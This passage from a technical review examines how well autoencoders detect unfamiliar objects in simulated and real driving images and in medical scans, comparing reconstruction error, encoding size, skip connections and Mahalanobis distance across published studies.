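A much larger share of alarms would be false on the road, where unfamiliar objects are rare. If one frame in 1,000 contained such an object, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

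### The same networks on two simulators

The team then compared its eight set-ups with four designs from SelfOracle, the monitor by Stocco and colleagues. The four were a convolutional autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, a shallow autoencoder with a single hidden layer of 64 units, and a deep autoencoder with five fully connected layers. A fully connected layer links each of its units to every value in the previous layer, so it does not preserve the image's spatial layout. The team trained all four designs for 1,000 epochs.

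The table gives the AUROC for each network, with "error" for reconstruction error and "encoding" for the encoding score.

| Network | Skip connections | Epochs | Pro-SiVIC, error | Pro-SiVIC, encoding | CARLA, error | CARLA, encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | yes | 50 | 0.405 | 0.801 | 0.878 | 0.518 |
| Small | yes | 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.525 | 0.414 |
| Small | no | 50 | 0.386 | 0.849 | 0.906 | 0.528 |
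| Small | no | 1,000 | 0.808 | 0.878 | 0.929 | 0.582 |
| Large | yes | 50 | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.961 | 0.468 |
| Large | yes | 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.709 | 0.993 | 0.678 |
| Large | no | 50 | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.884 | 0.118 |
| Large | no | 1,000 | 0.902 | 0.696 | 0.332 | 0.122 |
| SelfOracle convolutional | no | 1,000 | 0.813 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.624 |
| SelfOracle shallow | no | 1,000 | 0.820 | 0.543 | 0.046 | 0.490 |
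| SelfOracle deep | no | 1,000 | 0.897 | 0.702 | 0.165 | 0.052 |
| SelfOracle variational | no | 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.560 | 0.202 | 0.199 |

No network was best on both simulators. The small network with skip connections had the highest AUROC on Pro-SiVIC (0.976) but was close to chance on CARLA (0.525). The large network with skip connections had the highest AUROC on CARLA (0.993), where it caught all 50 vehicle images while flagging only 8% of the empty roads, or about four images.

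The encoding score, which had worked better with changes of colour on Pro-SiVIC, reached at most 0.678 on CARLA. Mosin and colleagues suggest that their networks did not learn useful encodings of the more complex scenes. Averaging each map over the frame may also have contributed, because a distant car or a cyclist occupies only a few positions and barely changes the average.

The authors stress that none of the SelfOracle designs beat their own best networks. The comparison favours their networks, because for each simulator they picked the best of eight set-ups by its results on the test images and compared it with a single version of each SelfOracle design.

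### Skip connections and training length

Skip connections bypass the bottleneck, so they should make unwanted reconstruction easier. On CARLA, after 1,000 epochs, they lowered the small network's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.525, as expected, but raised the large network's from 0.332 to 0.993. On Pro-SiVIC, skip connections raised the small network's AUROC from 0.808 to 0.976 and made almost no difference to the large network's.

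Mosin and colleagues attribute the large network's improvement to better copying of normal images, and their training curves support this. Without skip connections, the large network had a lower error on its training images than on the 130 held-out images of empty road, and skip connections narrowed the gap. Such a gap usually indicates overfitting, meaning that a network has learned details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Overfitting would be unsurprising in a network with 22 million weights trained on 389 images, although the researchers write that they saw no signs of it.

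Reconstructing the background more accurately can help detection because the score covers the whole frame. Suppose a vehicle adds 0.002 to a frame's mean squared error. If the background error varies between 0.010 and 0.020 across frames, that variation hides the vehicle's contribution. If skip connections reduce the background error to between 0.001 and 0.002 and the vehicle still adds 0.002, every frame with a vehicle scores above every empty one. Skip connections help as long as they improve the reconstruction of the road more than that of the vehicle.

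The error maps from the best CARLA network suggest that it was copying parts of the vehicles too. A red car stood out more than a grey one. In an image with a grey car and a cyclist, the largest errors were on the cyclist and part of the car's rear light, not on the grey bodywork. The network could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.993 without copying whole vehicles badly, because the parts it did copy badly were enough to raise the score of a frame whose background it copied very well.

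The small network may have had the opposite problem and learned to copy the vehicles along with the road. With skip connections, its AUROC fell from 0.878 after 50 epochs to 0.525 after 1,000, similar to the peak and decline that You and colleagues observed on industrial products. But the paper doesn't show this network's reconstructions of CARLA images, so readers can't tell whether it reproduced the vehicles intact.

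Longer training had mixed effects. On Pro-SiVIC, all four set-ups improved on reconstruction error between 50 and 1,000 epochs. On CARLA, two improved and two became much worse, including the large network without skip connections, which fell from 0.884 to 0.332. The paper nevertheless lists a positive influence of longer training among its CARLA findings. The authors warn that the networks had not settled after 50 epochs and that their scores were partly random then, so some of the good early results may be due to luck.

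They also conclude that only reconstruction error with skip connections worked on the more complex dataset. Their table contradicts this too, since the small network reached 0.929 on CARLA without skip connections and SelfOracle's convolutional autoencoder reached 0.903.

An engineer with only empty-road images would have to choose among these set-ups without knowing their AUROCs. The engineer could still measure the reconstruction error on held-out empty roads, which would have indicated the better choice for the large network on CARLA. The paper does not report this error for the small network, where skip connections made detection worse, so it is unclear whether the same check would have prevented the wrong choice there.

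### When vehicle images score lower than empty roads

For four of the networks in the table, CARLA images with a vehicle usually had lower reconstruction error than images of empty road. SelfOracle's shallow autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.046, so at almost any threshold it would flag a larger share of the empty-road images than of the images with a vehicle.

Reversing the score would turn the AUROC of 0.046 into 0.954, but one would need vehicle images to test on to know to do so. The same shallow design had an AUROC of 0.820 on Pro-SiVIC, where reversing the score would have lowered it to 0.180. Mosin and colleagues also compared the score distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are but not which one is higher. They caution against relying on it in such cases. For the encoding score of the large network without skip connections, the test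 gave a high value of 0.71, although the AUROC was only 0.122.

These networks copied frames with vehicles more accurately overall than frames without them, but they may not have copied the vehicles themselves well. The shallow autoencoder compresses an image of more than 200,000 values into 64 numbers and was not trained on cars, so it is unlikely to reproduce one in detail. The overall error was probably lower because the rest of the frame was easier to copy. A car may hide trees, road markings or shadows that would cause larger errors than the car does. The vehicle images may also come from stretches of road that look more like the training images.

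Mosin and colleagues do not test either explanation. The four networks differ widely in design, which suggests that the cause lies at least partly in the images. The researchers kept the landscape and weather the same for normal and anomalous images, but they do not say that each vehicle image had a matching image of the empty road from the same position. Rendering the same view with and without the car in a simulator, then comparing the errors, would show how much the car itself changed the score.

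Other backgrounds could therefore raise or lower these figures considerably, including the 0.993. The paper also reports only one result for most combinations of network, training length and dataset, with no repeated runs to measure the effect of the random starting weights. Bouman and Heskes found that these weights could determine whether an autoencoder had a blind spot. The gap between 0.332 and 0.993 is far too large to come from the choice of 98 test images alone, but it could partly reflect differences between training runs that are unrelated to skip connections.

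### The planned tests on real highways

The researchers conclude that autoencoders can detect vehicles "to some extent" but need testing on real data before being used in cars. In 2022 they were setting up experiments on two collections of real images, the Volvo Highway Dataset from the truck maker Volvo Group and Cirrus from Volvo Cars. Both are labelled, so the team could define some kinds of object as unfamiliar. They also proposed trying pedestrians and animals as anomalies, other weather conditions, and sequences of frames.

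No results from these experiments appear to have been published. *Comparing Input Prioritization Techniques for Testing Deep Learning Algorithms* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022), another paper from the same year, addresses a different problem. It uses standard collections of small images to compare ways of ordering test images so that those a classifier gets wrong come early. Orderings based on autoencoders scored between 0.532 and 0.744 on a measure that rewards finding errors early. Surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual the classifier's internal activations are for an image, scored between 0.785 and 0.914.

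## Strange objects in street scenes: the StreetHazards autoencoder baseline

Three years before the Volvo Cars experiments, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) tested an autoencoder on busier streets and far stranger objects. For *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*, they put whales, refrigerators and pirate ships into simulated towns and scored several detectors pixel by pixel. The autoencoder did much worse than detectors based on the outputs of a segmentation network, and by one measure its score was close to that of random guessing.

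### Simulated streets and held-out classes

For StreetHazards, one of the benchmark's two parts, the team placed 250 different 3D models in the CARLA simulator and rendered each scene with the object in it, so that its lighting and orientation match the surroundings. They considered this an improvement on Fishyscapes, where mismatched lighting can reveal a pasted object. The models include animals, furniture, weapons, musical instruments and a space shuttle. The team left out objects already in the simulator, such as trees and playground equipment. The 5,125 training images come from three simulated towns, the 1,031 validation images from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images from two more.

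BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs from BDD100K, a large labelled collection of driving images. The team chose motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies and moved every image containing one into the test set. This left 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. (The first version held out only motorcycles and trains.)

### A design borrowed from brain scans

The autoencoder follows a design from medical imaging. Baur, Wiestler and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Autoencoding Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, trained autoencoders on 1,360 scan slices from 83 people with healthy brains. They then looked for multiple sclerosis lesions in 980 slices from 49 patients by subtracting each reconstruction from the original slice. They measured success with the Dice score, which is 1 when the detected region matches the lesion exactly and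 0 when the two don't overlap.

With a "dense" encoding, a plain list of 512 numbers, the autoencoder scored 0.128. It failed to copy the lesions, as a detector should, but it also lost the folds of the healthy brain. A "spatial" encoding is a grid that preserves the layout of the image. With 64 maps, it scored 0.197 on an 8 by 8 grid and 0.586 on a 16 by 16 grid. The finer grid reproduced the folds, and the lesions still stood out.

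Brain scans suit this method unusually well. Baur and colleagues aligned every scan to the same atlas, removed the skull, reduced the noise and used only slices near the middle of the brain. Even so, they had to filter the error maps to remove small leftover errors, mostly from the brain's folds, and they discarded any detected region smaller than six voxels (3D pixels).

Hendrycks and colleagues used a four-layer U-Net with a spatial encoding and trained it for ten epochs. A U-Net normally has skip connections, but the paper doesn't say whether this one kept them. Basart's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), defines the anomaly score most clearly, as the absolute difference between the image and its reconstruction at each pixel.

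### The scores

The two most useful comparisons come from a segmentation network, which computes a raw score, or logit, for every class at each pixel. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The softmax baseline treats a pixel as anomalous if its highest probability is low. MaxLogit, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in a later version of the paper, uses the highest logit instead.

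Suppose a pixel has a logit of 9 for both car and truck, and very low logits for every other class. Its highest probability is only about 0.5, so the softmax baseline gives it a high anomaly score, even though the logits clearly indicate some kind of vehicle. MaxLogit gives it a low anomaly score because 9 is a high logit.

| Images | Detector | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | Autoencoder | 0.661 | 0.022 | 91.7% |
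| StreetHazards | Softmax baseline | 0.877 | 0.066 | 33.7% |
| StreetHazards | MaxLogit | 0.893 | 0.106 | 26.5% |
| BDD-Anomaly | Autoencoder | 0.640 | 0.007 | 74.1% |
| BDD-Anomaly | Softmax baseline | 0.877 | 0.037 | 24.5% |
| BDD-Anomaly | MaxLogit | 0.926 | 0.054 | 14.0% |

The autoencoder has an FPR95 of 91.7% on StreetHazards, which means that when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the pixels on strange objects, it also flags 91.7% of the ordinary pixels. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so this is barely an improvement.

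The autoencoder's AP on BDD-Anomaly is no better. Random scores give an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at 0.83% of the image on average. That would put the chance level at 0.008, slightly above the autoencoder's 0.007. The 0.83% dates from the version without bicycles, so the true chance level may be somewhat lower. The paper still describes all the methods as performing "substantially better than chance", which is hard to reconcile with the autoencoder's 91.7%.

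The FPR95 of 91.7% also implies that the autoencoder reconstructed parts of the strange objects more accurately than most of the street. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, the detector flags 91.7% of the ordinary pixels, and the 5% of anomalous pixels it misses must have lower errors than these. Some of those low errors may be coincidences of colour, as with the grey cars in the Volvo Cars tests, so they don't prove that the network reproduced the objects' structure.

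The scoring method probably overstates the autoencoder's performance. Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure separately for every image and then averaged the results. This in effect gives every image its own threshold, whereas a monitor in a car needs one threshold for all conditions.

However, the comparison was uneven. The segmentation network trained for 20 epochs with a label for every pixel, and its encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. The autoencoder trained for ten epochs without labels. The gap in the table therefore reflects the value of labels and pretraining as well as the weakness of reconstruction error. This unevenness matters little for a driving system that already includes a segmentation network, since MaxLogit then adds almost no computation.

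### Too poor a copy, or too good a one?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have failed because street scenes are more complex than brain scans or factory products and vary widely in layout and lighting. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2021) gives much the same explanation, and adds that an autoencoder that hasn't modelled ordinary streets properly can't be relied on to replace a strange object with something plausible.

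*Conditioning Latent-Space Clusters for Real-World Anomaly Classification* (2023) gives a different explanation. It states, citing earlier work, that a well-trained variational autoencoder will reconstruct unseen anomalies.

A larger network with more training should help if the autoencoder copies the street too badly, but could make detection worse if it copies strange objects too well. Comparing its average errors on ordinary and anomalous pixels with those of a better-trained network would help distinguish the two explanations, but Hendrycks and colleagues report only ranking metrics. The AUROC of 0.661 fits either explanation, or some of both.

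Dashcam video provides some evidence on whether better reconstructions help detect anomalies. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Dashcam Videos*, Haresh, Kumar and colleagues (2020) collected 474 truck dashcam videos from YouTube. They trained on 254 videos of normal driving and tested on 56 that contained collisions, near misses and other accidents. Their autoencoder reconstructed clips of 32 frames. When they doubled each dimension of its encoding grid, the encoding grew from about 400,000 values to 3.2 million, two-thirds as many as the clip itself. The reconstruction error fell from 0.344 to 0.244, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.712 to 0.637.

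This fits the second explanation only loosely, because an accident is not an unfamiliar object. Vehicles in a collision look much like vehicles in ordinary traffic, so an autoencoder that reconstructs traffic well should reconstruct most of a collision well too. In one video, the score was higher when a windscreen wiper blocked the view than when a car hit the truck. This is a failure for detecting accidents but mildly encouraging for detecting unfamiliar objects, although a wiper covering the lens is a much larger disturbance than a crate on the road.

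### Reconstruction against one-class classification

The main purpose of the dashcam study was to compare reconstruction with one-class classification, which needs no decoder. Haresh and colleagues trained a network to map each normal clip to 128 numbers lying as close as possible to a fixed centre. The anomaly score is the squared distance from that centre:

$$\lVert F(x)-c\rVert^2$$

where F(x) is the network's output for clip x and c is the centre. On the truck videos this gave an AUROC of 0.536, against 0.712 for reconstruction with the same type of encoder. Reconstruction also won on ShanghaiTech, a set of surveillance videos in which the anomalies are mostly cyclists, skaters and other things that don't belong among pedestrians, by 0.689 to 0.543.

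Haresh and colleagues suspect that the one-class network did not learn useful features, since its objective only requires features that the normal clips share. The autoencoder must at least preserve enough about a clip to reconstruct it. The result is therefore not evidence against Mosin and colleagues' encoding score, which draws its boundary around features that an autoencoder has already learned.

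Giving both networks information about how objects in the scene relate to each other helped very little, raising reconstruction to 0.715 and one-class classification to 0.547. All of these figures also depend on rescaling the scores within each video so that the lowest-scoring frame gets 0 and the highest gets 1. A live monitor could not do this because it requires the whole video, and the rescaling hides any difference in overall error between videos.

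### Where the error falls

A pixel score can locate a strange object only if the largest errors fall on that object, but there is reason to expect them at the sharp edges of familiar objects instead. Suppose a dark leaf with a brightness of 0.2 stands against a bright sky of 0.8, and the autoencoder's copy shifts the leaf's edge by one pixel. The error at that pixel is 0.6, even though the leaf is almost perfectly drawn. If the copy makes the smooth door of an unfamiliar refrigerator 0.05 too dark all over, the error at each pixel of the door is only a twelfth as large.

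The leftover errors on the folds of healthy brains follow this pattern, while the StreetHazards error maps are less specific. Hendrycks and colleagues report that anomalies did not stand out well from ordinary parts of the scene, but they don't break the errors down by class. The dataset labels vegetation, road and buildings separately, so it would be straightforward to measure whether foliage is responsible.

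The paper identifies one advantage of autoencoders. A segmentation network tends to have low confidence where two classes meet, so the softmax baseline and MaxLogit raise false alarms along the outlines of ordinary objects. An autoencoder has no classes and can avoid this problem, but the one tested still raised far more false alarms overall.

Feeney and Hughes (2021), in *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization*, question whether error maps show the source of the novelty at all. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and treated 5 to 9 as novel. For each image they computed the usual map of squared errors and also a saliency map:

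$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here r̄ is the average error over the image and xᵢ is the value of input pixel i. The saliency map shows how strongly a small change to each input pixel would affect the average error. The two maps can differ because one input pixel may affect many parts of the copy.

Feeney and Hughes counted how many of the ten most salient pixels in each image were also among the ten with the highest error. The most common count was four for familiar digits and two for novel ones. More than half of the pixels matched in 19% of familiar images and 8% of novel ones. They also measured the distance from each of the ten most salient pixels to the nearest of the ten with the highest error. The largest distance in each image averaged 8.9 pixels for novel digits, in images 28 pixels wide. The error maps often looked like an outline of the digit.

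They conclude that error maps are not good enough for locating novelty, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. It has no labelled novel region, since nobody can say which pixels of a 7 are unfamiliar, so it uses the saliency map as the reference. But a pixel can strongly influence the error without belonging to anything new. Two matches out of ten is also well above the roughly 0.13 matches expected by chance in a 784-pixel image. StreetHazards labels every anomalous pixel, so it gives more direct evidence that the errors fall in the wrong places.

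### Objections to the benchmark

Bogdoll and colleagues object that most StreetHazards anomalies are in places where they don't affect the driving task. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the objects' sizes and positions need not be realistic. This is a serious problem for estimating how many dangerous objects a detector would miss. It matters less for testing whether an autoencoder copies unfamiliar things, because a refrigerator is just as unfamiliar beside the road as on it. It also can't easily explain the autoencoder's poor results, since MaxLogit reached 0.893 on the same images.

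BDD-Anomaly avoids the artificial scenery, but its anomalies are not very strange. A train looks much like a bus, and Bogdoll and colleagues explain that another dataset, Vistas-NP, holds out people instead for this reason. Its 11,167 test images could also be used to test autoencoders with pedestrians as the unseen object. The resemblance between trains and buses probably had little effect on the BDD-Anomaly result, because trains account for only 180 of the 14,705 labelled trains, motorcycles and bicycles in BDD100K. The rest are motorcycles and bicycles, whose thin frames and spokes should be harder to copy than the side of a train, yet the autoencoder still scored only 0.640.

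A stronger objection is that the researchers put little effort into the autoencoder. Baur and colleagues trained theirs for 150 epochs on 1,360 small greyscale slices, or about 204,000 image presentations. The StreetHazards network was trained on about 51,000 presentations of colour images with 14 times as many pixels. It may have been undertrained, in which case its failure is better evidence that it copied streets blurrily than that it reconstructed unfamiliar objects too well. In the Volvo Cars results, longer training sometimes helped detection and sometimes ruined it, so they give no reason to assume that more epochs would have fixed the problem.

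The later works that list the StreetHazards result do not add independent support. Basart's dissertation and the paper by Fontanel and colleagues both give the same figures as the original (an AUROC of 0.661, an AP of 0.022 and an FPR95 of 91.7%), so all three evidently report results from the same trained network.

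## Narrowing the bottleneck and measuring distance inside it

If an autoencoder copies unfamiliar objects because its encoding has room to describe them, the obvious remedy is a smaller encoding. The encodings in some convolutional designs could be made much smaller. For example, the encoding of the smaller Volvo Cars network is more than twice as large as the frame.

How much such a network compresses an image depends on the number of maps. Each position on its grid represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels, which holds 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 colour values. The encoding stores one value per map at each position, so it is smaller than the image only if there are fewer than 192 maps. With 16 maps, it has 40 × 24 × 16 = 15,360 values, a twelfth as many as the image.

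SelfOracle's convolutional autoencoder, which Mosin and colleagues also tested, has a 16-map bottleneck at this resolution. Its encoding is 32 times smaller than the small Volvo Cars network's. After equally long training, its AUROC for reconstruction error was within 0.03 of that of the Volvo Cars network without skip connections on both simulators. This gives no sign that so much compression helps, but it isn't a clean test of encoding size because the networks also differ in their other layers.

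One likely reason is that most blocks of a photograph need far fewer than 192 values. A block of plain colour needs three. A block with a straight edge between two colours needs about eight: three for each colour, one for the angle of the edge and one for its position. Sixteen values per block are therefore enough to reconstruct the flat sides and edges of a truck that the network has never seen. An encoding this small limits fine texture but does little to limit which objects can appear in the reconstruction.

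### Too few values for an ordinary road

Encoding the whole frame in a few numbers limits the network much more tightly, because it can no longer describe each block separately. SelfOracle's shallow and deep autoencoders have 64 values in the bottleneck, and its variational autoencoder has only two. These three designs did fairly well on Pro-SiVIC's plain scenery but far worse than chance on CARLA.

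A bottleneck of 64 values is too narrow to capture either an unfamiliar vehicle or the trees, shadows and bends of an ordinary road. Reconstructions of normal scenes are therefore blurred too, by an amount that varies from scene to scene.

Suppose that narrowing the bottleneck raises the error on the invented truck from 0.012 to 0.060, as intended, but also raises the background error from 0.015 to between 0.025 and 0.035, depending on the scenery. The old alarm threshold of 0.020 would now flag every normal frame, so engineers would have to raise it to about 0.035. A frame with a background error of 0.030 and a truck covering 10% of the picture scores 0.9 × 0.030 + 0.1 × 0.060 = 0.033. This is below the new threshold, so the truck still raises no alarm, even though the network now reconstructs it badly.

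### Whether a small encoding rules out copying

The strongest case for small encodings comes from medical imaging. Cai, Chen and Cheng, in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, set out to prove that a small enough encoding makes the identity shortcut impossible. Suppose that the layer before the encoding holds D values and the encoding holds d. If linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂ lead into and out of the encoding, they can pass on every possible input unchanged only if

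$$W_1W_2 = I$$

where I is the D-by-D identity matrix. This amounts to D² equations, and the two layers have 2Dd weights with which to satisfy them. Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution if d is less than D/2.

Their limit is looser than necessary. The product W₁W₂ can preserve at most d independent directions, while the identity matrix preserves all D, so the shortcut is impossible whenever d is less than D. Nonlinear layers have the same limit, because any continuous function from a D-dimensional space to fewer dimensions gives some different inputs the same encoding.

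Bouman and Heskes, however, found near-perfect copies of meaningless squiggles in an autoencoder with only two encoding values. This is consistent with what Cai and colleagues showed, because an autoencoder too narrow to copy everything can still copy particular things it should not. For example, the linear autoencoder that replaces both coordinates of a point with their average fails to copy (1, 3) but copies (100, 100) perfectly. Cai and colleagues also report that their networks reproduced some abnormal regions even without an identity shortcut.

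There is a real disagreement over a second argument in the same paper, which uses entropy, a measure of how much information a set of images contains on average. Let Xₙ stand for normal images, Xₐ for abnormal ones and Z for the encoding. Cai and colleagues argue that an ideal encoding satisfies

$$I(X_n;Z)=H(X_n) \quad\text{and}\quad I(X_a;Z)=H(X_n)$$

where H is entropy and I(X;Z) is the information that the encoding carries about the image. In words, the encoding should carry everything about normal images and nothing about the lesion in an abnormal one. They recommend reducing the entropy of the encoding until it matches that of normal images, which they say ensures that the network cannot represent or reconstruct anomalies.

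This goes further than the evidence. Cai and colleagues reduced the number of encoding values in their experiments and did not measure entropy. The number of values is a crude substitute for entropy, because a single value can take a great many levels. An encoding with few values can also leave gaps in the latent space. For example, one of Bouman and Heskes's squiggles came from an empty part of a two-dimensional latent space.

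### Four values for a chest, thirty-two for a brain

Smaller encodings did help with real medical images, up to a point. Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders on healthy scans from four collections, with each scan shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. RSNA and VinDr-CXR contain chest X-rays, while Brain Tumor and BraTS2021 contain slices of brain scans. The table gives the AUROC for telling abnormal images from normal ones.

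| Encoding values | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A bottleneck of four values worked best for both sets of chest X-rays, although a score of 0.613 is still poor. Brain scans needed 32 or 16 values. With a single value, the Brain Tumor score fell to 0.366, so images with tumours usually had lower errors than healthy ones, the same reversal as on CARLA.

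The identity shortcut can't explain why the wider networks here do worse, since all the sizes in the table are far below D, which was 1,024. When Cai and colleagues tried encodings above D/2 on the RSNA images, the errors stopped falling. The network still copied abnormal images worse than normal ones, so even then it had not learned to copy everything.

The researchers found the best size by looking at the test results, which they call undesirable. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparative study of anomaly detection in medical images, describes this as an unsolved problem for existing approaches, although it rates adjusting the latent size as the most effective control available. Choosing the size this way also affects the comparison with rival methods. Cai and colleagues report that a plain autoencoder of the best size beat more elaborate designs, but they gave each of those designs a latent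 size of 16 values and did not tune them.

Choosing the encoding size would be harder for street scenes. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger encodings for brain scans to greater variety, both between healthy people and between slices of the same brain. Street scenes vary far more than brain scans, so they should need an even larger encoding, which would give the autoencoder more capacity to reconstruct unfamiliar objects. A size tuned on pictures of cows and tyres also may not work for detecting a mattress.

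### A narrow model for highway patches

One way around this is to train the network on less varied images, so that a small encoding is enough. Creusot and Munawar (2015), in *Real-time small obstacle detection on highways using compressive RBM road reconstruction*, modelled only small patches of highway. They wanted to detect small objects, which are dangerous at high speed and which they believed existing radar and lidar could not detect.

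They used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that predates most convolutional autoencoders. One layer holds the pixels and the other holds hidden units, and connections run only between the layers. In the standard form, pixel values vᵢ determine the hidden values hⱼ, and the same weights wᵢⱼ then carry these back to produce a copy v′ᵢ:

$$h_j=\sigma\Big(b_j+\sum_i w_{ij}v_i\Big), \qquad v'_i=\sigma\Big(a_i+\sum_j w_{ij}h_j\Big)$$

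Here σ is the sigmoid function, and a and b are bias terms. With few hidden units, the machine works much like a narrow autoencoder. Vojir, Sipka and colleagues explain in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* that the detector cuts the camera image into patches, passes each one through the machine, and takes the absolute difference between the patch and its reconstruction as the sign of an anomaly.

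On Lost and Found, the model has a reported AP of 0.131 and an FPR95 of 85.3%. The average obstacle covers only 0.08% of the picture, so random scores would give an AP of roughly 0.001. The model's AP is far higher, so some obstacles must stand out clearly. But the high FPR95 implies, as it did for the StreetHazards autoencoder, that the model copied parts of the obstacles better than it copied most normal pixels.

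That pattern is plausible for a patch model, because a patch from the middle of a grey crate looks much like asphalt and the model has no context outside the patch to distinguish them. The change of setting probably hurt performance too, since the model was trained on highway images and Lost and Found shows streets and parking lots.

Lane markings are also difficult because they are normal but look nothing like plain asphalt. In a related paper, *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection*, Munawar and Creusot trained a more complex Boltzmann machine to fill in road patches with markings and expansion joints where the surroundings suggest them, so that the system would not treat these as anomalies. Vojir and colleagues later built another narrow road model, with a bottleneck of four channels.

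### Mahalanobis distance

Even with a well-chosen bottleneck, the linear autoencoder copies the distant point (100, 100) without error. But if the encoding is the average of the two coordinates, this point has an encoding of 100, while the training points have encodings between 0 and 2. A detector could therefore measure how far an encoding is from the training encodings, as well as the reconstruction error.

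Denouden, Salay and colleagues, in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, do this with a distance that takes account of how the training encodings are spread:

$$D_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here z is the encoding of the new image and μ is the mean of the training encodings. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each encoding value varies and how the values vary together. The formula measures distance in units of the usual spread in each direction.

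Suppose an encoding has two values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The first point follows the usual pattern, while the second combines a high value with a low one, which hardly ever happens in the training data.

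Denouden and colleagues add this distance to the reconstruction error:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\alpha\,D_M(z)+\beta\,\ell(x,x')$$

where ℓ is the reconstruction error. They set α and β to one divided by the standard deviation of each score on held-out normal images, so that neither dominates the sum. The two parts catch different anomalies. If the training encodings in the linear example have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the point (100, 100) has an error of 0 but a distance of 198. The point (1, 3) has an encoding of 2 and an unremarkable distance of 2, but its error of 1 gives it away.

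### Results on handwritten digits

Denouden and colleagues tested the combined score on MNIST. They trained each autoencoder on a single digit, treated the other nine as anomalies, and tried ten bottleneck sizes from 2 to 798. One network, trained on 0s with a bottleneck size of 16, reconstructed some examples of other digits better than about half of the test 0s. The table gives the FPR95 for some of their networks.

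| Training digit | Encoding values | Reconstruction error alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8.8% | 1.4% |
| 0 | 798 | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 100.0% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 27.2% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 32 | 99.8% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 64 | 93.4% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 32 | 100.0% | 43.0% |

Narrowing the bottleneck did not reliably solve the problem by itself. For networks trained on 8s, reconstruction error had an FPR95 of at least 99.8% at all ten bottleneck sizes. The digit 1 may be the reason. Yoon and colleagues found that autoencoders reconstruct it unusually well, and 1s make up more than a tenth of the digits other than 8, so a detector that misses nearly all of them can't catch 95% of the anomalies.

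Even with the best bottleneck for reconstruction error chosen for each digit, adding the latent distance to the score lowered FPR95 for eight of the ten digits. The combined score also worked with wider encodings, and its best results came at sizes between 8 and 64. This makes sense because the combined score can flag an anomaly even when the autoencoder copies it well.

The distance can also make detection worse. With two encoding values and the digit 5, it more than doubled the FPR95, probably because two values were too few to separate the digits. It also generally did badly at 512 and 798 values. The network's convolutional layers had already reduced the image to 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 values, so the extra encoding values largely repeated one another, which makes the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably.

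### From one digit to a road

A single digit is a far simpler normal class than road scenes, and Denouden and colleagues left natural images and multiple normal classes for future work. The formula treats normal encodings as one cloud around one mean, but road images may form several clouds, such as day and night. If two clouds centre on −3 and 3, the mean is 0, and an encoding at 0 gets the best possible score even though it lies in the empty space between them. Yoon and colleagues found that their autoencoder accurately copied some inputs with encodings in this kind of space, so both parts of the combined score could fail on the same image.

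Estimating the covariance matrix also takes far more data than the highway experiments had. The matrix would have about 240 billion entries for the 491,520 values in the smaller Volvo Cars network's encoding. Averaging each map over the frame, as Mosin and colleagues did for their encoding score, leaves 512 values, but 256 training images are still too few. Their averaged encodings can vary in at most 255 independent directions, so the matrix has no inverse unless engineers adjust it or reduce the encoding further.

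A more basic objection is that an unfamiliar input's encoding can be close to normal ones. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the latent space don't always work for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their mixture of a 0 and a 1 came from the border between the two digits' encodings. An encoder also gives many different images the same encoding, as the averaging example does with (1, 3) and (2, 2).

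The combined score offers some protection here. If the decoder receives only the encoding, a truck it reconstructs well and an empty road can't have identical encodings, because the decoder would then produce the same image for both. But the difference between the encodings may be small compared with the normal variation between roads, and skip connections remove the protection altogether.

### Shaping the latent space with examples of anomalies

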